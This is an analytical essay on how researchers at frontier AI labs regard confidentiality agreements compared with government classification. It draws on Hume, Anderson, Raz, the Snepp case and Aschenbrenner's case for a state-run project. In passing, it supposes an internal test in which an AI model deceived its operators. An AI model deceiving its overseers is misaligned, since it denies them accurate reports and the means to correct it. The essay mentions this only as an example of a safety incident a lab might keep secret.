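# Company secrecy and state classification at frontier AI labs: which researchers accept, and which holds

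## Two kinds of secrecy and what researcher buy-in means

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep much of their technical work secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this mainly by contract. New researchers sign a confidentiality agreement promising not to disclose their employer's secrets, and trade secret law backs that promise. Governments can also classify information, which restricts it to authorised people on national security grounds. Many people in AI policy expect researchers to tolerate company secrecy but resist state classification. If that is right, a government that wants AI research better guarded might have more success pressing the companies than taking over the work. The expectation is plausible, but real cases only partly fit it.

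Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her terms included a lifetime promise not to disparage Google. Her own project aimed to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. In April 2026, Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified AI work. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the next day and used sick leave and holiday to stay away until she resigned in October.

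She objected to the use of the technology, so the fact that she tolerated the company's secrecy for almost three years and the state's for less than a day does not show that she found the company's more acceptable. She told Biddle that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people, and she had already clashed with Google over a cloud contract with Israel. In the end she did not accept the company's rule either, since she gave interviews while the promise still stood and while she thought Google might sue. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, also describes a fight over the Pentagon deal itself in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

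The wider protest did involve secrecy. More than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). They were objecting to what classification would hide from them, not to keeping their own methods secret.

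A cleaner test would put the same research under both company secrecy and state classification, and a proposed rule may provide one. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, is weighing whether to require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters story. A clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that it may give a person classified information. A cryptographer at one of the labs might have signed her confidentiality agreement without protest and already withhold results because her employer tells her to. Under such a rule, she might have to withhold the same results because the government tells her to. Whether she would mind depends on her buy-in, meaning her acceptance that a secrecy rule is justified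 rather than just her obedience to it.

### How each regime works

Under company secrecy, the employer decides what is secret. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. No official has to approve the label. The duty falls on people who have agreed to keep the secret and on anyone who gets it by improper means. Lawyers call a breach misappropriation. A rival who works out the same information independently has no duty to the company. Protection lasts until the information becomes generally known. A court can forbid the use of a stolen secret or award damages, according to Arvin Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of a manual for US government classifiers. Deliberate theft can also be a federal crime in the United States.

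Employment terms can reach further than trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause like Liguori's forbids criticism, and criticism need not contain any secret at all.

Classification starts with the president, who delegates the power through agency heads to a small group of officials. The historian of science Peter Galison, in *Removing Knowledge* (2004), counted 4,132 of these "original classifiers" in 2001, of whom 999 could mark something Top Secret. They made about 260,000 original decisions that year. People below them made nearly 33 million more, because any document that draws on classified information takes on the highest marking among its sources.

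Under the Defense Department handbook that Galison follows, a classifier first determines whether the government produced, owns or controls the information. It is unclear whether privately funded AI research meets this condition. The classifier then estimates the harm from disclosure. Expected "damage" to national security makes the information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. In Galison's account, information was usually classified for less than ten years, but a classifier could justify a longer term, for instance if disclosure might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. About four million Americans held clearances at the time. A clearance holder who breaks the rules can lose the clearance and therefore the job, and may be prosecuted under the espionage statutes.

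Nuclear weapons information falls under a harsher rule. US law treats it as Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation, whoever creates it, with no official decision needed and no expiry date. Galison gives the example of a person without clearance who thinks up a new way to channel X-rays inside a hydrogen bomb and writes it down. Strictly, the law forbids that person to possess the page. A method of separating uranium isotopes becomes Restricted Data only once it shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of bomb material.

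The regimes therefore differ most in how they treat someone who discovers a thing independently. Trade secret law lets that person use and publish the discovery, while the Restricted Data rule forbids them to disclose it. For a researcher who values finding things out, this may matter more than the length of the prison sentence or the label on the document.

### Objective and subjective secrets in a lab

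How hard a secret is to keep depends on its kind. Quist divides government secrets into subjective and objective ones, a distinction the physicist Louis Ridenour made in 1945. A subjective secret is somebody's decision, such as the date of an invasion. It is brief and easy to understand. Its owner can change it at the last moment, and it stops being secret when the troops land. An adversary can get it only through theft or a leak, because study would not reveal it.

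An objective secret is a fact or technique that others can discover for themselves. For example, the number of neutrons a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits is the same in every country. Such secrets usually take long reports to explain and a trained reader to understand. They do not change, and they can last for years if discovering them takes a lot of work. Ridenour explained the contrast to a Senate committee in 1946. If he thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, his listener cannot find it out. If he keeps the critical mass of uranium-235 to himself, the listener has to work it out without his help, which may be annoying, but his silence "cannot keep you in ignorance".

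Quist counts engineering technique as objective too, although there are usually several ways to reach the same result. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could solve the same production problems if they spent the money, labour and time, and called it "merely a case of relative speed".

Frontier labs hold secrets of both sorts, and four types cover most of what they protect.

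*Model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, do not fit neatly into Quist's scheme. Nobody could rediscover one particular set of weights, any more than Ridenour's listener could guess his number, but a rival with enough chips and skill can train a model that does much the same work. Weights are far too large to memorise or let slip in conversation, so guarding them is mostly a matter of computer security, which means controlling who can reach the files and how much data can leave the network. A loss is so serious because the copy is complete, and the thief has the model without needing to understand how it was made.

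*Algorithmic insights*, knowledge of how to train or run models better, are objective secrets that people carry in memory. A lab can try compartmentalization, limiting each person to the secrets needed for their own task, but researchers who cannot see each other's results work more slowly, and people who leave still remember what they learned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. That seems right, because securing a file server doesn't stop researchers from telling others what they know. Some insights consist of hundreds of small fixes and would take weeks to teach, but others may fit in a sentence, such as the news that a certain approach works at all. Nuclear officials kept even the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably, Galison suggests, because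 it revealed something about the process.

*Product plans* are subjective secrets. A launch date is easy to pass on, but few people need to know it, the lab has to keep it secret only briefly, and the lab can change it if it leaks. Quist holds that trade secret law does not protect such secrets at all. He reasons that companies can guard a short-lived secret themselves, whereas a manufacturing process has to stay secret for years while more and more people learn it, and a court can put a price on it more easily. But his source for the exclusion is a legal treatise from 1939. The current definition depends on value and reasonable protection, so some product plans may well qualify today.

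*Safety findings and incidents* are a mixture. An incident, such as a model misbehaving in an internal test, is an event in the company's own history, so outsiders cannot deduce it, but an employee can reveal it in a minute. Unlike a launch date, it does not expire, and the lab cannot change it. It is also the kind of secret that employees are most likely to think the public should know. A finding about what models can do is easier for others to reach, because they can run similar tests. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are a very clear example of an objective secret, because they lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

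### From open publication to withholding

Many researchers now under these rules entered the field under different terms. For about a decade, technology companies drew academics from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, as Albergotti (2024) recounts in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* described the transformer, the design OpenAI then used to build its GPT models.

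An early departure from open publication came in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 until later that year, citing the risk of misuse. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a commercial race. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how it was trained, citing competition as well as safety. Albergotti found that by February 2024 the top firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception and still released much of its work. According to Daniel Zhang of Stanford, the big companies kept publishing papers, but the papers were less likely to explain how the most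 advanced models worked.

The justification researchers heard thus shifted within a few years from preventing misuse towards protecting a lead. A researcher could sincerely accept the rule for one of these reasons and find the other unconvincing.

What labs kept secret in 2026 depended on the subject, at least in cryptography, where the record is clearest. In July Anthropic published two attacks produced by its unreleased model Claude Mythos, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and one on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, notes that the company also described the research process. By December Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding both their methods and the exact timing of their newer discoveries, and they were consulting the US government on what to disclose and when.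 *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". A researcher at either company now works under a confidentiality rule that her employer imposes and the state helped shape, so it is harder to say whether she is accepting the company's secrecy or the state's.

### Justified, obeyed, effective

Three questions about any secrecy rule are easy to confuse: whether researchers think it is justified, whether they obey it, and whether the secret holds. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

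Researchers' obedience to a secrecy rule is poor evidence that they accept it. DeepMind's researchers worked for years under the non-disparagement clause before some of them petitioned their managers, in autumn 2026, to remove it so that they could speak publicly about the dangers of AI. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) describes the petition, drawing on a Washington Post report. Google replied that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee said anonymously that the point of an unenforceable term was "to basically intimidate people". The petitioners objected to a ban on criticism and were not asking for the freedom to publish training methods, and a person can easily want one without the other. Liguori's public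 complaints, too, were about Google's contracts and conduct.

Researchers can also buy into a secrecy rule that no employer or government imposed. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on fission. Galison thinks the ban worked, because German scientists spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite, which was much more useful. A faulty German measurement of graphite probably contributed too, so he may give the ban too much credit. Still, the physicists believed in the rule and kept it, and an objective secret lasted long enough to matter.

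Objective secrets can also fail when everyone behaves well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed a leak from the other to find weaknesses in the same field of cryptography, and a third lab could find them even if everyone at both companies obeyed the rules. Small hints can shorten the search. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* (2026) describes a series of clues around the two labs' mathematical breakthroughs, including vague social media posts by employees. Such a post may disclose no trade secret, but a competent rival can still infer from it that there is something to look for.

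## Consent and state authority as grounds for a duty of secrecy

Whether a researcher finds a secrecy rule justified depends partly on why she thinks it binds her. A lab can say that she agreed to it. A government can say the same to people with clearances, but it can also claim authority over people who never agreed to anything. If consent is what makes secrecy legitimate, company secrecy has an advantage, which might explain why researchers would accept it more readily. That advantage is limited, because a lab employee's signature doesn't fully settle whether she has a duty of secrecy, and people with clearances sign an agreement too.

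### What makes an agreement binding

The argument from consent holds that a researcher owes her lab secrecy because she agreed to it in exchange for pay, shares, and access to computing power and colleagues. If she then publishes the lab's training method, she breaks her word. Her belief that the method should be public does not excuse her, because she could have refused the job. On this view, the rule binds her even if it is unwise, as long as she accepted it freely.

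A signature shows free acceptance only if the signer knows what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative and, in a continuing arrangement, can leave it. A lab employee partly meets each condition.

A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement understands its terms in a general way, but she cannot know the secrets it will cover, since most of them do not exist yet. She accepts that her employer will decide later what is confidential. If she was thinking of training methods when she signed, she may find three years later that the same clause covers a test in which a model deceived its operators. She agreed to the clause, but it is harder to say that she agreed to keep quiet about such a test.

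A strong researcher may also have offers from several frontier labs, but all of them want confidentiality, and few other places have the chips to train frontier models. Her promise still counts, just as we expect surgeons to keep patients' confidences even though they cannot practise anywhere without promising to. But because she cannot do this work without agreeing to secrecy, her signature shows only that she thought the job was worth its terms. She may never have thought the terms fair, which buy-in requires.

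The freedom to leave is the oddest of the conditions to apply to a promise of secrecy, because such a promise would protect nothing if it lapsed on resignation. A researcher who resigns stops acquiring new secrets but must still keep the old ones. It then matters a good deal what she would lose by leaving, which may include unvested shares, or the right to stay in the country if her visa depends on the job. Employers can also add terms when someone leaves, as OpenAI once did when it put departing employees' shares at risk unless they signed a new promise not to criticise the company. A signature obtained that way is weak evidence of consent.

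### Hume on people who stay

Many researchers joined before the labs turned secretive and stayed while the rules tightened. A lab might say that by staying they consented.

Philosophers call this tacit consent, and the best-known attack on it is David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume was answering people who held that anyone who lives under a government has silently promised to obey it. He objected first that a person can consent by implication only if she thinks the matter depends on her choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. His second objection was that many people cannot leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compared saying that such a peasant consents by staying to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by remaining aboard,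 when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

A lab researcher is in a much better position than that passenger, because she chose to join and can usually find work elsewhere. She is more like the foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws, whom Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent. But the comparison covers only the rules she knew about when she joined. If her lab later stops publishing, or starts consulting an intelligence agency about what to disclose, she may stay because she agrees, because her shares haven't vested, or because she hopes to change the policy from inside, so staying doesn't by itself show that she consents.

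Hume added that people expect and depend on the foreigner's allegiance much less than the native's, although the foreigner's is more voluntary. The freedom that makes a researcher's consent to company secrecy credible also makes it less dependable, because she can choose another lab as freely as she chose the first.

Habit can also produce acceptance where nobody asked for consent. Hume thought that time accustoms people to rulers they first regarded as usurpers. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, similarly describes how many American scientists grew used to classification while working on secret projects during the Second World War. They then accepted it for some basic research too, although it went against their earlier practice. This gives reason to doubt that researchers' resistance to classification, where it exists, will last.

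Hume's deeper objection was that promises are no firmer a foundation than authority. He argued that we should obey a government because society could not survive otherwise, and that we should keep promises for much the same reason, since people cannot trade or cooperate where nobody keeps their word. Both duties rest on the needs of society, so "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other". A researcher who keeps her employer's secrets because she promised to, but regards state secrecy as mere force, still has to explain why promises bind. Her explanation may also support some state secrets.

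She can reply that promises let people choose which duties to take on, and that this control is worth having even if promises and laws are useful for similar reasons. Hume himself called consent the best foundation a government could have, and complained only that governments almost never have it. A lab often does have its employees' consent, at least when they start work.

### Anderson on the employer as a government

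The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in her 2015 Tanner Lectures that most workplaces have a government, which she says exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. She therefore rejects the assumption that companies, unlike governments, only make contracts with people. Managers can change their orders without notice or appeal, read employees' email, forbid certain subjects of conversation, and dismiss employees, which is the workplace equivalent of exile.

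Anderson calls this government "private" in the sense that it is none of the business of the people it governs. They may have no right to know about a matter, their interests may not count, they may have no part in the decision, or they may have no way to hold the people who decide to account. A lab's secrecy rules fit this description closely. Executives decide what is secret and which employees may know it, and the employees cannot vote the rule out or remove the people who made it. An employer's control can also extend to what workers say off duty, and Anderson reports that only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for that speech.

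It is unclear how much of this applies to well-paid AI researchers. Anderson was describing most American workers, and Cetty's *Talking About Private Government* summarizes her as arguing that exit is viable for only a small minority. A researcher whom several labs want to hire is as likely as anyone to be in that minority, and her bargaining power also gives her a voice that a warehouse worker lacks. When DeepMind staff petitioned against their non-disparagement clause, Google at least answered them.

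But the ability to leave only partly answers the complaint. A researcher who moves to a rival lab exchanges one set of unelected managers for another. Competition between labs limits how badly they can treat her, but it doesn't give her a vote. Anderson also observes that people support such a regime more the higher they rank in it, partly because they profit from it. A researcher with a large shareholding has a motive to find the company's secrecy reasonable, whether or not it is, so even her sincere acceptance may be poor evidence that the rule is legitimate.

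### Authority without individual consent

Governments mostly cannot rely on consent to justify their authority, so its defenders use other arguments. The most familiar is the democratic argument that citizens have an equal say in electing the people who make the rules, so those who lose a vote have to comply until they can win the next one. On this view, a researcher who thinks a secrecy law is foolish can campaign against it but has to obey it in the meantime.

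This argument is stronger for Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act, than for most other classified information, which rests on executive orders. A president issues those orders under his own constitutional powers and can replace them without a vote in Congress, so they have a weaker democratic basis, though they still have one. The argument also applies less well to the many researchers at American labs who are not citizens, because they never had an equal say. They resemble Hume's foreigner, and any authority over them has to rest on their decision to come or on something other than voting.

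A second argument appeals to fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. This applies to the physicists who stopped publishing on fission in 1940. Each one's silence was useful only if the others kept silent too, so a physicist who published would have benefited from her colleagues' restraint while making it useless. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot create an obligation by giving someone benefits she never asked for. His objection applies to national defence, since nobody can decline it. Fair play therefore seems a stronger argument among researchers who have joined a common effort than between a researcher and the state.

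The third argument does not need voting or shared sacrifice. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority has to serve the people it directs. It does so by helping them act on reasons they already have. The theory has several parts:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person it directs. Raz calls this the dependence thesis.
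- Under the normal justification thesis, the authority is legitimate if she would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement.
- A legitimate directive then replaces her own weighing of the matter. She does not treat it as one more consideration to put on the scales.
- In the later version of the theory, the question must also be one where reaching the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would fail this condition, however good the adviser.

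Suppose a cryptographer at a lab finds a weakness in a widely used cipher. She already has reasons to avoid helping thieves and to get the weakness repaired. But she can't tell which hospitals and banks still use the cipher, how long they need to replace it, or whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about the weakness. If a government agency knows these things and wants the repair as much as she does, she will probably act on those reasons better by following its timetable. On Raz's view, the agency then has authority over her on this question, even if she has signed nothing.

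Small changes to the case weaken that conclusion. If the secret is a training method, she may know more than any official about how soon rivals will find it. If the agency wants to leave the weakness unfixed so that it can read foreign messages, it is acting on reasons she may not share. Raz's theory therefore gives no government a general licence to classify, and whether a researcher has a duty of secrecy can differ between subjects and even between researchers.

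The same test applies to an employer. A lab's security staff may understand attempts to steal model weights much better than its researchers do, which gives the researchers a reason to obey beyond their contracts. But when a lab hides an embarrassing incident, it probably isn't serving any reason the researchers already had, except perhaps their interest in the share price. A researcher who took Raz's theory seriously would therefore accept some company secrets and some state secrets, but not all of either.

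Secrecy also makes the test unusually hard to apply. To know whether she should defer, the researcher has to judge whether the classifying official is more reliable than she is, and much of the evidence may be secret. Quist writes that officials in this position usually defend themselves by saying that others would agree with them if they knew what the officials know. That may be true in a given case, but the researcher cannot check.

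Some philosophers think Raz's theory of authority leaves out what is special about democracy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that it cannot explain why people have a reason to comply with a democratic decision apart from the quality of its results. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects the normal justification thesis as the test of a legitimate democracy. If these critics are right, and Congress bans publication of a research result after open debate, the ban might bind even a researcher who correctly thinks it a mistake. An agency that privately persuaded her employer to withhold the same result could not claim that kind of authority, even if its judgement were better.

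### Clearance holders sign too

The US government asks almost everyone to whom it gives classified information to consent to secrecy by signing a contract, Standard Form 312. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the executive branch, explains the contract in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. To get access, a person needs a favourable clearance decision, a signed form, and a need to know the particular information for her work. When the government revised the form in 2013, nearly five million people held clearances and had to sign it, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

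Judged by the same conditions as the lab employee's consent, this consent is fairly good. Signers get a briefing and can ask for reasonable time to think. The form names the criminal statutes they might break. They are liable only if they know, or reasonably should know, that the information is classified or that officials are deciding whether to classify it. They cannot change the form, and refusing to sign means losing access and possibly the job, but a lab may be just as unwilling to rewrite its confidentiality agreement for one recruit.

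The duty to protect classified information lasts for life unless an official releases the signer in writing or the government declassifies the information. If a secret appears in the press, the signer still may not confirm it, whereas a trade secret would have lapsed. The promise also still applies when she changes jobs, because ISOO designed the form so that people would not normally need to sign a new one when they moved. A lab researcher, by contrast, makes a separate promise to each employer.

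But the signature creates only part of the duty. ISOO says it is meant to inform people of their responsibilities and make it easier for the government to take civil or administrative action against them. The criminal statutes apply regardless, and officials must warn an employee about them even if she has not yet signed.

The courts have treated signed promises to the state in the same two ways. Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and promised to publish nothing about it without its approval. He reaffirmed his secrecy obligations when he left in 1976. He then published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without showing it to the CIA first, and received about $60,000 in advances. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

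The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against him in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The majority made him surrender his profits from the book and left in force an order to submit future manuscripts for review. It stressed that he had signed the agreement voluntarily and did not claim duress. His consent made the case easier, but the majority did not think the state's power depended on it. In one footnote, it said the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on him "even in the absence of an express agreement". In another, it suggested that his duties and his access to secrets could have created a relationship of trust on their own.

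Snepp also promised more than Standard Form 312 requires, since the form does not require signers to submit their writing for review. A researcher who signed only that form would have to keep classified information secret, but she could publish an article on an unclassified subject without asking anyone.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three dissenters, compared Snepp's promise to a non-compete, a contract term that bars an employee from joining a rival for a period. Courts do not enforce a non-compete just because someone signed it. It must be reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, the public interest must not outweigh that interest, and the term must not last longer or reach further than necessary. Stevens quoted a 1916 British decision that let an employer protect its secrets but not stop a former employee from using skills he learned at work. Snepp's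 promise had no limit of time or scope, and the government conceded that he had revealed no secrets. Stevens thought a court might well refuse to enforce the promise.

The majority in *Snepp* replied that private law meant to preserve competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract the CIA director makes to protect intelligence. They called the agreement reasonable, but decided the case without full briefing or argument. The lab employee and the intelligence officer both sign, but a judge may narrow a private employer's term if it is excessive, and the majority declined to apply the same scrutiny to the government's. This difference seems more important than consent. A researcher could sensibly prefer company secrecy because of it, without believing that her own consent was especially free.

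### One discovery by four people

Suppose an AI model helps someone find a much faster attack on a cipher that banks use, and the law allows the government to classify the result. (It is uncertain whether the law allows this for privately funded work.) What the discoverer has consented to depends on who she is.

An employee at a lab has agreed to let her employer decide what is confidential, and she would probably expect that to include this result. If the lab withholds the attack until banks can change their systems, her promise covers the case. If the lab secretly sold the attack to a maker of spyware, her contract might still cover it, but it is hard to believe that she meant to agree to that. She has promised the government nothing. If the lab consults an agency and then tells her to stay silent, the promise that covers this instruction is still one she made to the lab.

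*A cleared contractor* works for a private company on a government project. She has signed Standard Form 312, and probably an agreement with her employer too. By signing the form, she accepted that officials decide what is classified and that her duty of secrecy lasts for life. Like the lab employee, she never agreed that this particular attack deserves secrecy, but she can formally challenge its classification. ISOO's booklet describes procedures for doing so, with an impartial review, a right of appeal and protection from retribution. If she discloses the attack, the government cannot dismiss her, because she is not its employee. It can revoke her clearance, keep her employer from using her on classified projects, sue for anything she earned from the disclosure, and possibly prosecute her.

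*An employee whose work the government classifies after the lab has hired her* is in the weakest position of those who signed anything. Unlike Hume's passenger, who was asleep when he came aboard, she chose to join, but she accepted her employer as the judge of what is secret, and now the government is the judge. She could not have agreed to this in advance, since ISOO tells agencies not to let people sign the form before they are getting a clearance. The form doesn't cover information that officials might classify later, so she has not broken it by discussing her method before they began to consider classifying it. From then on she must seek a clearance and sign, or leave the project and perhaps the company. If she is not an American citizen, she generally can't get a clearance, so she doesn't have that choice. If she leaves, she will still remember the attack. Her contract with the lab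 still forbids her to disclose it, and any further duty to the state would have to come from a statute.

*An outsider who makes the same discovery alone* has not agreed to keep it secret. Trade secret law leaves her free to publish. A rule like the one for Restricted Data would forbid it, and in 1979 a court stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Because the outsider has made no promise that the government could enforce, only an argument like Raz's or the democratic theorists' could justify such an order.

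She still ought to wait, for the sake of the account holders, if publication would let thieves empty their accounts before the banks could respond. The other three have the same moral reason to wait, and it does not come from anything they signed. The fission physicists acted on it before any law required them to. Contracts and classification also designate someone to decide when people disagree about how much harm a disclosure would do, or when the person holding the secret would gain by publishing it. Much of the argument over company and state secrecy is about who should decide.

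### What secrecy owes the public

The account holders signed neither agreement. A researcher's promise to her lab can settle what she owes the lab, but it cannot cancel what either of them owes other people. If a lab's model caused serious damage in a test, outsiders would have just as strong a claim to know about it even if every employee had agreed to stay silent. The same is true of an official secret that millions of clearance holders have promised to keep.

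In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok thought that individuals may normally decide what to reveal about themselves, but that secrecy needs a justification when it accompanies power over others. In her chapter on trade secrecy, she doubted that companies could claim privacy on the same grounds as individuals. They can argue that secrecy rewards investment, but that gives them little reason to conceal a danger to the public. Military secrecy has a stronger basis, since a country may be unable to defend itself if its enemies know its plans. It also carries larger risks, because it can hide mistakes and exclude citizens from decisions about war. On this approach, a lab has a good claim to hide its training methods but a poor one to hide a dangerous incident. A government has a good claim to hide a weakness in a cipher while people still rely on the cipher, and a worse one once they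 have stopped using it.

Secrets of this kind have harmed citizens before. Quist thinks that unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the public's trust in the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy alleged that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but his opponent could not use it because it was classified. Kennedy won very narrowly. Voters had to choose without this evidence on one of the election's main issues, though nobody can show that the secret decided the result.

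Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can control some secrets without knowing them, by debating the rule in advance or examining the decision afterwards. A town, for example, can decide whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. Thompson ruled out hiding the fact that something is being kept secret, because then nobody outside can ask whether the secrecy is justified. Rahul Sagar was less hopeful in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Legislators and judges who oversee secret programmes depend on officials for information, and even when they learn enough to judge, they often have to do so in secret, so citizens have to trust them as well. Sagar concluded that leaks are sometimes a necessary check, but a troubling one because the leaker is unelected and often anonymous.

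The American record gives Sagar's worry some support. The Freedom of Information Act lets people ask judges to review a refusal to release classified documents, but Quist found that judges usually defer to the agencies. As of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a ruling that rejected an agency's claim of classification. A court did so in 1995, in a decision Quist describes as unique. There is also too much classified material for any committee to read it all. Galison estimated that about five times as many pages were being added to classified holdings each year as to the great research libraries.

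Still, the state has accepted limits on its secrecy, at least in principle. The executive order behind ISOO's booklet forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and citizens can vote out a president who ignores that rule. They cannot vote out a lab's executives or use the Freedom of Information Act against a private company, so company secrecy is less accountable than state secrecy at its best. But it silences fewer people, because researchers outside the lab can still test its models and publish what they find, which a strict classification rule might forbid.

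Aftergood (2011), in *Two Cultures of Secrecy and Disclosure*, notes that officials take the legitimacy of government secrecy for granted while many journalists and citizens do not. He suggests that governments could narrow this gap by keeping secrets only for the clearest and most widely accepted purposes. The same advice would suit the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI partly met Thompson's condition by announcing their cryptography findings while withholding the methods. People can now debate the arrangement, although their elected representatives have not yet voted on it.

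## Arguments for company secrecy and for a state-run project

The best-known argument for putting frontier AI under state control starts from the idea that a secrecy rule can fail even when everyone accepts it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thinks companies cannot protect their secrets from a determined foreign government, and that the American government will take over the work once it realises this. His critics reply that a state project would drive away the people who make the discoveries, or would give too much power to whoever ran it. Some also think companies could guard their secrets well enough with the government's help.

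### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Aschenbrenner expects someone to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by about 2030. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. If he is right, the labs' model weights and algorithmic insights are among the United States' most important military secrets.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the essays, he argued that the labs guarded these secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up guards its software. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or compartmentalization. Researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties, and a Chinese lab could have offered any of them $100 million to move. In the short run, he worried more about the theft of methods than of model weights, because an old model would gain a rival little, while the labs were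 already working out the methods behind future ones. He estimated that keeping those methods secret could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

He thinks private firms can keep secrets. Several people told him that at quantitative trading firms, an hour's conversation with a competitor could give away almost all of a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. Labs that copied them could probably cope with ordinary industrial espionage. He also thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them.

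The case for the state therefore depends on the further claim that China will eventually make stealing AI secrets its first priority. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could then probably get the weights even if a lab had done everything a private company can do. Getting the chance below ten percent would more or less require a government project. Only a government can threaten leakers with prison, investigate staff as deeply as the clearance system does, and draw on what the NSA knows about foreign spies. But the estimate comes from one anonymous expert and applies more to weights than to insights.

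Another essay, *The Project*, forecasts how a government project would come about. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, to alarm Washington in about 2026 or 2027. The project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the labs, the cloud companies and the government would probably form a joint venture rather than make lab researchers government employees. The labs would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Defense Department. They would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

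His second reason for wanting the state in charge would apply even if the labs had perfect security. He does not think a chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

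In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The Commission mainly proposed long-term government contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Researchers could therefore stay in their current offices and jobs, unlike in the wartime Manhattan Project, which put scientists on secret sites under an army general. The secrecy rules would depend on the contracts' terms.

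### What the advocates expect of researchers

Aschenbrenner assumes that researchers will join a government project out of duty. He tells them that the work will be stressful but "it will be our duty to serve the free world". He openly says the conditions will include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a sealed and guarded facility, and "reduced freedom to leave". He reports that most of his San Francisco friends had never considered a government project but found the idea obvious once he raised it. This is weak evidence that they would join, because a researcher can be sure that the government will step in and still plan to work elsewhere.

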